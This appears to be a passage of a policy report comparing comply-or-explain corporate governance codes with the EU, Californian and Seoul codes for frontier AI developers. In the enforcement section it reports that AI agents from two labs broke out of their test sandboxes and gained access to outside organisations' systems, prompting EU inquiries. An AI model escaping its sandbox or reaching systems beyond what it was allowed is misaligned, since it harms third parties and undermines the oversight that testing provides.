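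Rose found that each additional recommendation a Danish company followed or explained well was associated with a return on equity 1.3 percentage points higher. The link was not significant when he used Tobin's Q or compared disclosure and profit a year apart. When he tested three parts of the code separately, scores on executive pay were associated with return on equity but not return on assets, the reverse was true of board composition, and scores on risk management were associated with neither. If better pay policies made companies more profitable, both measures should probably have risen. Average return on equity was also negative that year, and one company lost more than twice its equity, so a few companies with large losses could have produced much of the link with return on equity.

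In Germany, by contrast, Ali found that a company one point higher on the index had a return on equity about 2.2 percentage points lower. Its Q was also 0.12 lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Among large companies, both specific and generic explanations were associated with worse performance. Among small ones, the association held only for explanations that described an alternative practice or partial compliance. Ali suggests that the market may prefer compliance to explanations of any quality, and that explanations may alert investors to underlying problems.

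The result for large companies may simply reflect how often they depart from the code. Ali counts the explanations of each kind, so a company with ten specific explanations has also departed ten times. If companies with more departures perform worse, both kinds of explanation will appear harmful even if investors value the specific ones. Ali also dropped the 14 companies that reported no departures, so the sample lacks the most important comparison group for companies that explain well.

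### Why the results differ

Some of the conflict comes from scoring. Suppose a code has 47 provisions. One company follows all of them, a second follows 40 and explains well why it departs from the other seven, and a third follows 40 and gives no explanation.

| Scoring rule | Follows all 47 | Follows 40, explains 7 well | Follows 40, explains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance only | 47 | 40 | 40 |
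| Danish study | 47 | 47 | 40 |
| Canadian study | 47 | 54 | 40 |
| British and German studies | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Only the Canadian scoring rule gives a company that departs from recommendations and explains well a higher score than one that follows them all. Luo and Salterio reasoned that a company would design and justify its own arrangement only if it gained from doing so. When they scored the same companies by more conventional rules, the links with value and profit weakened or disappeared. That may be because their rule is the most accurate. But companies can score highly under it only by departing often and explaining well, and those companies may have other things in common, such as good lawyers.

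The averaged score used in Britain and Germany does not depend on the number of departures. A company with one unexplained departure scores 1, while a company with twenty departures, half with specific explanations and half with boilerplate, scores 3.5. At least half of the British scores were 5, probably because most of those companies followed the whole code. About half of the British companies in Seidl and colleagues' comparison had reported doing so. The link between score and value in Britain may therefore mainly reflect compliance, with explanations contributing little.

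Ullah and colleagues attribute the difference between the countries to ownership. British shareholders depend on published reports, whereas in Germany employees, banks and shareholders have representatives on the supervisory board and learn more from inside the company. Large shareholders other than financial institutions held 38 per cent of the average German company in their sample, compared with 8 per cent in Britain. This fits Arcot and Bruno's finding that unexplained departures were associated with lower profits at widely held British companies but not at family ones.

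Differences between countries cannot fully explain the mixed results, because findings conflict even within Germany. According to Ali, Drobetz, Schillhofer and Zimmermann found higher valuations at companies with better governance ratings in a sample of 91. Bassen, Prigge and Zöllner found that greater compliance went with a lower Q among 100 large companies in 2005. Stiglbauer found no link among 100 companies in 2007, and Mahr, Nowak and Rott found that compliance made no difference to share prices in the short or long run. These researchers measured compliance or governance in general and did not grade explanations, so it remains unsettled whether even compliance itself goes with better performance in Germany.

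Differences in the years studied explain less. Ali noticed that German companies tended to reuse their explanations year after year. That could remove a gap in returns, because investors would have reacted already, but a gap in Q should persist as long as investors value the explanation. The statistical method also matters. When Ullah and colleagues switched from ordinary regression to a method designed to account for past performance and stable company traits, their German estimate rose about thirteenfold, though neither estimate differed significantly from zero. To separate these causes, a study would have to apply all the scoring rules to the same companies, in at least two countries and over the same years.

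### What else could produce a link

Good performance may lead to better explanations, rather than the reverse. A company that has just had a good year can afford to pay someone to write a careful governance report, while one that is struggling to survive may copy last year's. Rose could not rule this out. Any gain in profits from better governance should take time to appear, but the Danish link was clearest within a single year.

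Reverse causation can also hide a real benefit of explaining well. MacNeil and Li found that shareholders seemed to tolerate persistent departures from the code by FTSE 100 companies while those companies did well. Successful companies may therefore feel free to explain badly, as Morrison did before 2004. If they do, companies that explain badly will perform better than their governance would lead us to expect.

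A third factor may affect both explanations and performance. Suppose Tarnside hires an able finance director who gets customers to pay faster and also rewrites the governance report. Profits and explanations improve together, though neither caused the other. Most of the researchers controlled for company size and industry, but nobody has a good measure of a finance director's ability. Comparing each company with itself over time could control for stable traits, but most companies repeat their explanations for years, which leaves few changes to study.

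The researchers also judged for themselves which explanations were good. In the study by Ullah and colleagues, the first author read all 600 reports. Rose accepted that another researcher might have given slightly different scores. He invited companies to contest scores of zero, but fewer than 5 per cent replied, all of them with low scores. He then reassessed the other companies on the same points.

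One of Rose's examples of a good explanation is from the Danish company S.P. Group, which said it had no age limit for directors because a limit would be discriminatory and capacity and contribution mattered more than age. Any company could have written this, so Arcot and colleagues would have had to class it as general and put S.P. Group in their second portfolio. The Danish and British results are therefore partly about different things, though both sets of researchers describe them as being about good explanations.

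A scorer who knows that a company later collapsed may also read its old explanations more harshly. Two people who don't know how the companies fared should score the explanations separately and compare results. Arcot and Bruno's graders worked independently, but most researchers who linked explanations to performance describe no such check.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

Shareholder returns are a sensible test for provisions that protect shareholders. If a nine-year limit on the chair's service is useful, it should eventually leave shareholders better off. But many risks fall on people who own no shares in the company, and in those cases a careless company may earn more than a careful one.

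Suppose Tarnside could save £2 million a year by pressure-testing only a tenth of the valves it sells to chemical plants. Doing so would create a 1 in 100 chance each year of a leak that does £500 million of harm to people living nearby, for which the courts would make Tarnside pay £20 million. Tarnside would pay an average of £0.2 million a year in compensation, so its shareholders would gain £1.8 million a year on average. The neighbours would lose an average of £4.8 million a year after compensation.

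There is a 95 per cent chance that no leak happens over five years. A researcher who compared five-year profits would probably rank the careless Tarnside above an otherwise identical company that tested every valve. If Tarnside had explained its testing policy persuasively, the researcher might conclude that good explanations go with good performance. Share prices would reflect the danger only as far as investors expected Tarnside itself to pay for the damage.

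Governance codes are meant to serve different groups, which complicates the comparison of Britain and Germany. Ullah and colleagues point out that the British code's stated purpose was to serve shareholders. The German code was also supposed to promote the trust of customers, employees and the general public, and it could do that without raising any company's Q. The problem is worse with voluntary safety codes for AI developers, since most of the people they are supposed to protect hold no shares in the developers.

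Rose found no significant link between profit and companies' scores on the four Danish recommendations about risk management. The companies' controls could still have made a difference to safety that profit did not reveal. One of the four recommendations asked companies only to decide whether to set up a whistleblowing scheme, so a company that decided against one had still complied. Rose warned against concluding that risk management was unimportant, because there were only four recommendations and most companies scored highly.

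Some researchers have studied social responsibility instead of profit, though they measured what companies disclosed about it. Ali reports that Chan, Watson and Woodliff found more disclosure among better-governed Australian companies, while Rashid found that compliance with the code in Bangladesh was associated with less. These disclosures are again the companies' own accounts, so they cannot replace a record of injuries, spills or defective products.

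### Accounts, failures and penalties

None of the researchers who graded explanations used fraud, corrected accounts, actual failures or regulators' penalties as the outcome. None of the 24 studies that Ali reviewed, dated 2004 to 2022, tested whether better explanations of departures from a governance code led to fewer such events. The closest research is on compliance or disclosure in general.

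Three of the teams in Ali's review looked at the risk of failure. Bravo-Urquiza and Moreno-Ureba studied 35 large Spanish companies from 2013 to 2016 and found no link between overall compliance and financial distress, though high compliance with the recommendations on boards was associated with less distress. Younas and colleagues found that greater compliance was associated with less distress among 152 Pakistani companies, using the Altman Z-score, which predicts bankruptcy from accounting ratios. S. Ali, Liu and Su found lower default risk at better-governed Australian companies, but only those with strong growth prospects. The Pakistani and Australian teams estimated the risk of failure rather than counting actual failures.

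Other studies looked at outcomes closer to misconduct. Melgarejo found that Peruvian companies that qualified for a good-governance index, based on audited self-assessments, published more reliable accounts. Honigsberg found less misreporting at American hedge funds after the securities regulator made them file disclosures. Ali treats that requirement as a form of comply-or-explain, but Honigsberg's result shows the effect of having to disclose, not whether funds that explained themselves well were more honest than those that did so badly.

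In Barzuza's work, Nevada companies had to correct their accounts more often than Delaware companies, but the two groups differed in the company law that governed them, not in how they explained departures from a code. Her figures still help show what a direct test would need. Suppose a researcher followed 100 companies that explained well and 100 that explained badly for five years. If the first group corrected their accounts as often as Delaware companies and the second as often as Nevada companies, the first would make about 37 corrections and the second about 62, a gap that chance would seldom produce.

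However, adjusting for industry and other traits cut the difference between the two states to 20 to 30 per cent. A gap of that size, about 37 corrections against 46, could easily be due to chance, so the researcher would need several times as many companies. Returns and profits are much easier to study because every listed company reports them every year, which is probably one reason researchers have relied on them.

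## Who judges the explanations, and does stronger enforcement help?

Companies have little reason to write better explanations if nobody judges them. The British code leaves the judging to shareholders. In Germany, Haar recounts, Gerhard Cromme predicted that capital markets would punish companies that did not follow his commission's code.

### What shareholders press for

A shareholder who judges an explanation properly bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a pension fund owns 1 per cent of a company worth £500 million, and that reading the governance report, meeting the chair and checking the answers would cost £10,000. If this raised the company's value by 0.1 per cent, the shareholders together would gain £500,000. The fund's share would be £5,000, half of what it spent. Counting departures from the code costs almost nothing, so if the fund presses the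 company at all, it will probably be for compliance.

The British evidence fits this. Most of the companies that Arcot and colleagues followed did not improve their explanations before complying, as they probably would have if shareholders had been objecting to weak reasons. In November 2005 the chairman of Informa complained in the Financial Times that some shareholder organisations ignored explanations, or criticised companies for not ticking every box.

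Some shareholders may hear a company's reasons for not complying in private. Arcot and colleagues replied that a company with a convincing reason could print it at hardly any extra cost, and that telling only some shareholders carries legal risks. Their reply is weaker where one family holds most of the shares.

### Tolerance while profits last

Shareholders in the supermarket chain Morrison apparently did not object to its departures from the code while it was doing well. Morrison had no non-executives, and its 2004 report stated only that the directors were mindful of the code's provisions and regularly reviewed the situation. The company issued its first profit warning in July 2004 and three more in quick succession. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive, David Jones, in March 2005. In May it told its annual meeting that it could not forecast its financial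 position for the coming year. It appointed more independent non-executives in July and September, while the chief executive resigned and Sir Ken Morrison stepped back from running the business.

Shareholders therefore got compliance rather than a better explanation, and only after their shares had lost much of their value. Arcot and colleagues think this is common, but one company's case is not enough to tell how common.

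MacNeil and Li (2006), in *“Comply or Explain”*, found similar tolerance of "serial non-compliers", companies with an established record of departures. In 2008, Marks & Spencer planned to make its chief executive, Stuart Rose, chairman as well. According to *Explaining rather complying can be good business for both investors and issuers* (2008), a blog post, some investors accepted the breach because they credited Rose with a dramatic turnaround. Others, including the normally quiet Legal & General, had concerns.

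Investors can defend this tolerance, since years of good results are some evidence that an unusual arrangement does no harm. But independent directors matter most when executives are about to make a serious mistake, and a run of good years may not include such a moment. Morrison's record before 2004 showed that its managers could run supermarkets but gave little evidence of whether anyone on the board could have challenged them over buying a large rival.

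This tolerance also makes departures harder to interpret. Shareholders who leave a departure alone may have accepted the reason for it or may just be content with the dividend. When a company starts complying, it may be trying to calm investors after a bad year, without having become more careful.

### Directors under pressure

Some companies describe pressure to comply rather than explain. *Flexible or Not?* (Sanderson, Seidl and colleagues, 2010) draws on 48 interviews from 2006 and 2007, mostly with company secretaries in Britain and in-house lawyers in Germany. Almost all the British interviewees reported a move towards full compliance. One called comply-or-explain "a bit of a myth" for FTSE 100 companies. Another was infuriated by auditors who used a checklist and wrote "breach" beside anything that did not match the code exactly. Others mentioned the press, or said that on trivial points,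 defending an explanation took more of managers' time than complying.

Directors probably overstated the pressure to comply. Only about half of the 30 largest British companies followed the whole code at the time, so large companies could depart from it. Investors also remembered things differently. One described a meeting at which directors complained that they had to lose an excellent non-executive because he had served nine years. The investors told them, one after another, to keep him and explain, but the directors insisted that he had to go.

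Sanderson and colleagues found little evidence that investors were increasing the pressure, and concluded that directors had come to expect punishment that might never come. But the study had only a few investors to compare with the directors. A fund manager who is relaxed in a meeting may also work for a firm whose voting staff apply the nine-year limit to everyone.

Sanderson, Seidl and Roberts (2013) put more weight on uncertainty in a later analysis of the interviews, *The Limits of Flexible Regulation*. Investors might accept an explanation from a profitable company but reject the same one from a company making losses, and a board cannot easily predict which they will do. Full compliance avoids the risk of rejection. If many boards reason this way, full compliance is better evidence that a company is cautious about its reputation than that it believes in the provisions or controls the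 risks they address.

The interviews also help to explain why boilerplate survives. One British company secretary started each year from the previous year's text and was tempted to change little, partly because there was hardly any feedback. At a family-dominated German company, the supervisory board spent five minutes on the statement, which had taken an hour to draft. Companies seem to fear a reaction to departing from the code but to expect that nobody will read their reasons.

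Almost twenty years later, in March 2026, the FRC (2026) described much the same culture. It acknowledged that companies, investors and their advisers had come to regard departures with suspicion, and argued that companies therefore produce boilerplate and declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better. The FRC gave no figures, so its statement is best read as the judgement of a regulator that reviews annual reports every year.

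### Proxy advisers

Many funds hold shares in hundreds of companies and pay proxy advisers, firms that recommend how shareholders should vote. Haar reports a 2012 survey of the chairs of 165 companies listed in Frankfurt, in which 41 per cent of companies felt pressure to comply with the German code. They ranked proxy advisers as the strongest source of this pressure, the media second and shareholders only third.

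The ranking reflects what the chairs believed. Boards notice an adviser's public recommendation more easily than the opinion of a fund that later follows it, so some of the pressure the chairs attributed to advisers may have begun with shareholders. Even the largest companies resisted provisions they disliked. In 2011, only 68 per cent of companies in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, followed the recommendation to give supervisory board members incentive pay, one of the least popular recommendations in the survey.

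An adviser spares each fund the work of reading explanations, but it must cover many meetings in a short season. Applying a rule against re-electing any chair after nine years is much quicker than assessing Tarnside's pension transfer. If investors with 30 per cent of the votes follow such a rule, Helen Marsh could lose those votes without anyone weighing her company's reasons.

Advisers do not always apply their policies this strictly. Glass Lewis' *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026) covers the first season after a voluntary target of 40 per cent women on boards fell due. A third of FTSE 250 companies, about 83, missed the target, but the adviser made only 18 recommendations against them on that ground. The target is not part of the governance code, so this does not show how the adviser treats explanations for departing from the code. Shareholders also seldom defeat companies'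 proposals. They voted down no company's pay report in 2026, and the number of reports that drew at least 20 per cent dissent fell from 20 to 10.

The FRC now asks shareholders and advisers to build flexibility into their voting policies and to consider whether an alternative arrangement suits the company better. That would help with policies that penalise every departure from the code. But it does not make explanations any less work to read, so small investors will still be tempted to rely on a fixed voting rule.

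### Listing rules, statutes and courts

Governments could instead give the duty to explain more legal force. The duty rests on a listing rule in Britain and on a statute in Germany, yet full compliance was much rarer in Germany in 2006. Galle's five-country comparison cannot easily isolate the effect of legal form, because Britain had both the listing rule and the longest experience of comply-or-explain, which Galle also linked to better results.

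The interviews suggest another reason for the gap. British company secretaries mostly thought their code described what good companies already did, and they found its drafters easy to reach. Many Germans, especially at smaller companies, thought a government commission had imposed their code on them. One company rejected the whole code, saying that it obeyed the law and that lawmakers who wanted more should pass a law. A statute that requires such a company to publish a declaration cannot make its directors take the recommendations seriously.

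Shareholders can sue over an incorrect statutory declaration. In February 2009 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on a declaration by Deutsche Bank. The code recommended that the supervisory board tell the general meeting about conflicts of interest, and the bank's board had not done so. The court held that shareholders can challenge the annual vote approving the boards' conduct if the declaration was incorrect and the directors knew or should have known it. In September 2009 the court added that the error must matter to a reasonable shareholder.

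These rulings make a false declaration riskier but do little about poor explanations, because a company that discloses a departure and defends it with boilerplate has still declared it truthfully. The penalty is mainly embarrassment, since the annual vote does not release directors from liability under German law. The rulings do give boards a reason to report doubtful cases as departures, so some German companies may look less compliant because they are being careful about the law.

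Lawmakers can also make a code's recommendation mandatory. After about a third of companies refused to publish each executive's pay, the German justice minister gave them another year and then legislated. Interviewees complained that the companies had only used a right the code gave them. Under the statute, only a three-quarters majority of shareholders could exempt a company, for up to five years. This moved the decision from the directors, whose own pay was at stake, to the shareholders, who were supposed to judge the explanation.

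Arcot and colleagues propose making the two provisions on the number and independence of non-executives compulsory, partly because unexplained departures from them outnumbered specific explanations. They count each specific explanation as a benefit of flexibility, since a law would have stopped a company that had a reason to depart, and each unexplained departure as a drawback. Unexplained departures also outnumbered specific explanations for the provision on pay committees, but specific explanations were clearly more numerous for those on the senior independent director and the audit committee.

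The method gives every departure equal weight, though one badly chosen pay committee might do more harm than ten missing senior independent directors. It may also overstate the benefits of flexibility, because many of the specific reasons firms gave were temporary, such as a sudden resignation. Arcot and colleagues point out that a law could allow for these with a grace period.

### Public monitors

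The Dutch government set up a committee to monitor its code, which Sanderson and colleagues interpret as an admission that market monitoring was not enough. The committee surveys compliance each year and looks for gaps and ambiguities in the code. The mix of specific, generic and missing explanations in Dutch annual reports hardly changed between 2005 and 2009, when the committee was already at work. Explanations might have got worse without it, but an annual survey of the whole market puts little pressure on any one company.

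Spain's market regulator, the CNMV, can require companies to supply information about their governance and can publish what it finds about their actual compliance. The comparison of European monitors suggested that closer examination of this sort tends to yield lower measured compliance rates than box-ticking. It is better suited to finding undisclosed departures from the code than to judging whether a disclosed one makes sense.

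France's Haut Comité de Gouvernement d'Entreprise comes closest to judging explanations. The business associations Afep and Medef created it in 2013 to monitor their own code, and it can take up an individual company's case. A company that rejects its recommendation must publish the committee's opinion and its own reasons for disagreeing, so shareholders can compare the two for free. The committee's weakness is that Afep and Medef, which represent the companies, also appoint its members.

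A monitor's choice of what to publicise also affects how companies behave. One German interviewee complained that the code commission's boasts about high compliance rates had turned the rule into "comply and don't bother us with explanations". If a monitor instead published the share of departures explained with specific reasons, companies would have a different target.

### A regulator for explanations

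Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, asks whether the codes need more regulatory oversight. He notes that no British body is responsible for assessing companies' statements, which leaves the job to shareholders. If shareholders mostly don't assess them, the case for a regulator is strong, because everyone would share the cost of reading the statements instead of a pension fund bearing it alone.

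In Board Agenda, Shrives and Brennan called shareholders apathetic and recommended an oversight body for explanations, modelled on the panel that reviewed companies' financial statements. They also complained that the FRC demanded "convincing" explanations without saying what would make them convincing. The FRC's five criteria of 2026 partly address that complaint.

Britain has moved some way in this direction without creating such a body. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reported that the FRC's chairman, Sir Win Bischoff, had announced scrutiny of companies' explanations. In 2025 the FRC found explanations "clear, meaningful and context-specific" (ICAEW, *Governance reporting*, 2025), but a year later it found their quality inconsistent. Its 2026 guidance also quoted examples of poor explanations without naming the companies, so the criticism does not harm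 their standing with investors.

The objection to going further is that a powerful reviewer would discourage departures altogether. *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'?*, a 2012 report of discussions between companies and investors, allowed regulators at most to support shareholders, not to replace them. Shrives and Brennan themselves warned that "comply-or-else" would bring box-ticking and misreported compliance. Their warning concerned compulsory rules, but a regulator that can reject explanations might have a similar effect. If boards already defer to an auditor's checklist, they would probably do the same with an official who could overrule them.

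In the four-company example, with random checks and an official template, a specific explanation is worth 10 to a careful company and costs it 2 with counsel or 8 without. Suppose the regulator checks one explanation in four, and the company must also pay to answer its questions. Without counsel, the careful company gains only 2 from explaining before any checks, so it stops once a check costs it more than 8. With counsel it gains 8, so it stops only once a check costs more than 32. A burdensome review would therefore deter small careful companies long before large ones, and specific explanations would again come only from companies with good lawyers.

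The danger is smaller if the regulator checks the facts and leaves shareholders to judge the merits. At Tarnside it could ask for the minutes of the yearly review of Marsh's performance and the timetable for the pension transfer, which the company could send in an afternoon if they existed. Shareholders would still have to judge whether Marsh should stay, but they could rely on the facts they were given.

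Marchetti and Passador, by contrast, defend governance codes as flexible and innovative but would soften comply-or-explain to require fewer explanations. This would spare companies from writing explanations that nobody reads, but it would also give outsiders less information about the few companies that explain their departures well.

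## How far do the codes for frontier AI work by comply-or-explain?

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, can also choose whether to follow a code. The main one is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. A developer that does not sign it has to explain what it does instead, much like a listed company that departs from a governance code. But the AI code rests on a law that binds every developer offering a model in the EU. A British board may keep its chair for twelve years because it prefers to, whereas a developer's explanation has to show that it meets the law in another way. For example, a developer cannot stop reporting serious incidents because it finds the reports unhelpful.

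### From the law to the code

The EU's AI Act sets the duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market to document them and to have a policy for respecting copyright. Article 55 also requires developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

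A duty to "assess and mitigate" risks does not specify which tests a developer must run. The European Commission therefore appointed independent experts to draft a more detailed code, with comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security covers Article 55. The Commission reports in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

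A developer joins the code by having a senior executive sign a form. There is no deadline for signing, and a signatory can withdraw at any time (European Commission, 2025). It can also opt out of individual chapters, as xAI did with two of the three. If the code changes, each signatory can choose whether to sign the new version. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, focuses on checking whether signatories follow the code.

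A developer that does not sign the code, or that opts out of a chapter, must show by other adequate means that it meets the duties. It reports its measures to the AI Office and explains how they ensure compliance. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with the code's. For example, a developer might let only its own staff test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, although the code also calls for outside evaluators. The developer would name that difference in its gap analysis, and might argue that its team had more time and better access to the model than any outsider could get. The AI Office could accept the argument, reject it or ask to test the model itself.

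The Commission warns that developers outside the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. Developers whose methods are better than the code's face these extra requests just as careless ones do. A careful developer might therefore sign just to avoid them, as some British boards comply for fear that investors will reject their reasons for not complying. The cost of answering matters less than it would for a small listed company, since a developer that can pay to train a frontier model can probably pay for lawyers.

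### What following the code proves

The Act reserves the "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators assume that such a company complies with the Act unless they have evidence to the contrary. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, overstated what signatories gain when it wrote that the code offers this presumption.

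Following the code is only evidence of compliance with the Act, and the Commission weighs that evidence case by case. It could decide that a signatory has followed the code but still falls short of the Act. This may matter little in practice, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. It may also count adherence in their favour when it sets a fine.

The Act originally let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the Union, which might have left non-signatories with no other accepted way to show compliance. An amending regulation of July 2026 removed this power, as shown in the new text on the Future of Life Institute's site about the Act. A developer's option to decline to sign and explain is therefore more secure than it was when the code appeared.

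### Substitutes inside the safety chapter

Signatories still have to explain some choices after signing. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has no general clause that lets a signatory depart from any measure as long as it explains why, but it allows several specific substitutions.

A signatory describes in its framework how it will assess and control the risks of all its models, and explains in a Model Report why the risks of a particular model are acceptable. The AI Office normally receives both documents without redactions.

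| What the signatory does | Condition | Where it gives its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a listed security measure | The replacement achieves the same objective | Model Report |
| Releases a model without outside evaluation | The model is no riskier than an earlier reference model, or a proper search found no qualified evaluator | Model Report |
| Relies on a newer or unusual method | The method is suitable and necessary for managing the risk | Records that the AI Office can request |
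| Fails to follow its own framework | It plans a remedy if the failure could recur | An internal assessment, at least every 12 months |

The rule on security measures, Measure 6.2, comes closest to a governance code. The chapter pairs each listed measure with an objective. For example, one objective is to prevent unauthorised access to a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, in storage or transit. The listed measure is to encrypt them and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a type of security chip. A developer could instead keep its keys in a central tamper-resistant device if it showed that this also prevents unauthorised access.

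This is stricter than the British listing rule, which requires reasons but not a substitute, and much closer to the Commission's 2014 recommendation on governance reporting. The pairing also lets the reader judge the alternative without having to guess what the provision is for.

Other substitutions are more tightly limited. A signatory may go without an outside evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one, but it must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A signatory that uses its own testers only because it prefers them breaks the commitment, even if it explains why. A recital in the chapter recognises that alternatives with equal or better results and greater efficiency deserve wider adoption, but a recital only guides how to interpret the commitments.

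The AI code lets smaller companies put less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help in arranging outside evaluations. The Cadbury Committee also made allowances for small companies, but it relied on them to explain which provisions they could not meet. The AI code already contains some allowances, so a small signatory that uses them has less to explain.

The public sees little of this. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticised this because it limits outside scrutiny of developers.

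CSET also pointed out that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk, though they have to define the limits in advance so that they cannot adjust them at the moment of release. This protection is limited because a signatory can update its framework, provided it records how and why in a changelog and the new version is still at least state of the art. A developer that finds a limit inconvenient could try to rewrite it, and the AI Office would then have to judge the stated reason.

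### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

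Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it information that no developer would put in a report.

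The first difficult case concerns AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of their tests during the summer and gained access to outside organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such testing as research.

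If those lawyers are right, the code goes further than the law. Its safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and lists sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model) among the security measures. A signatory whose sandbox failed might have broken a promise to the Commission without breaking any rule that the Commission could fine it for, and might lose only the trust that signing was supposed to earn.

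By late November the Commission had publicly gone no further than requesting information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Until it takes such steps, nobody can tell how it will treat a poor explanation.

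### California and Seoul

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, such as how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer decides what to promise on each subject, so there is no outside code to depart from.

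As enacted, the law requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer follows its framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

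The law requires a developer to comply with its framework or amend it, and to publish a justification for the amendment. If the framework promises an outside evaluation before every release, a developer that skips one breaks the law even if it publishes its reasons. It can skip the evaluation legally if it first changes the promise to "where practicable" and publishes a justification.

When Tarnside keeps its chair too long, Provision 19 stays the same, so anyone comparing companies over time can measure the departure against it. A developer in California that amends its framework changes the standard along with its conduct, and a reader has to compare the two versions to see what the developer gave up. Developers also have a reason to promise little at the start, since a vague framework is harder to break.

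The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, were an earlier and weaker form of the same idea. The companies agreed to publish protocols for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. METR counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had not published one. No regulator could penalise them for that or make them explain why.

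The published policies also differed in content. Nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight stated conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Under a governance code, the four companies that stated no such conditions would have had to disclose and explain the omission, but here readers have to notice it themselves.

| | British governance code | EU code, safety chapter | SB 53 as enacted | Seoul commitments |
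|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the detailed standard | The FRC | Independent experts, with the Commission's approval | The developer, on subjects the law lists | The developer |
| What a company must do to depart | Publish its reasons | Use a permitted substitute and justify it | Change its framework and publish its reasons | Nothing |
| Who can read the reasons | Everyone | The AI Office | Everyone | Nobody, unless the company volunteers them |
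| What happens if it fails to do so | It breaks the listing rules | It breaks the code, and possibly the Act | It risks a civil penalty | Possible criticism |

### Who judges, and how many they can compare

Shareholders judge the explanations companies give under governance codes, but each shareholder usually gains too little from a careful reading to justify the effort. The AI Office does not have this problem, because reading explanations is its job. It can also demand documents and test models, which shareholders cannot do. It is much closer than any British body to the regulator Keay considered for overseeing explanations.

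The Office's evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100. They assumed the chapter would cover only 5 to 15 companies, in which case the 36 staff would come to between two and seven per company. That is far more attention than investors give to a governance statement, but the models are much harder to assess than a board, and the most capable ones generally need an updated report every six months.

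The AI Office is the only outsider guaranteed to see a company's full reasons. If it misjudges an explanation, no analyst or rival fund can point out the error. In California, anyone can read the justification for a change, but the readers most likely to object are researchers and journalists, who cannot vote against the company's directors.

The small number of companies also limits what anyone can learn by comparing them. Arcot and colleagues compared 245 companies. Suppose ten developers fall under the safety chapter, five explain their substitutions well and five badly, and three of the ten later have a serious incident. Even if all three had explained badly, chance alone would produce that result one time in twelve. Dividing the ten by size or ownership, as the studies of listed companies did, would leave only one or two in each group.

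The number of companies may grow. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and they asked the Commission to adjust the rules so that the duties still apply only to the most advanced ones. A larger group would make comparison easier, but it would include companies with far less capable models, whose records would reveal little about the leading developers.

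### Who bears the harm, and what outsiders can check

Most provisions of a governance code protect shareholders, who also judge the explanations, but the safety chapter protects people who may have no connection with the developer. Every signatory must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Victims could lose far more than the company ever repays, as could people living near the plants that use Tarnside's valves. This is a good reason for a public body, not investors, to judge the explanations.

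Outsiders can see much of a company's governance, such as Helen Marsh's length of service. They can also test whether a public AI model refuses requests for dangerous instructions. But they cannot see how capable the model is without its safeguards, how well the developer protects its parameters, or what the developer's staff do with unreleased models.

The chapter narrows this gap for the AI Office and for selected evaluators. Signatories should give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Each Model Report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. This lets the Office compare what a model did with how the developer interpreted it.

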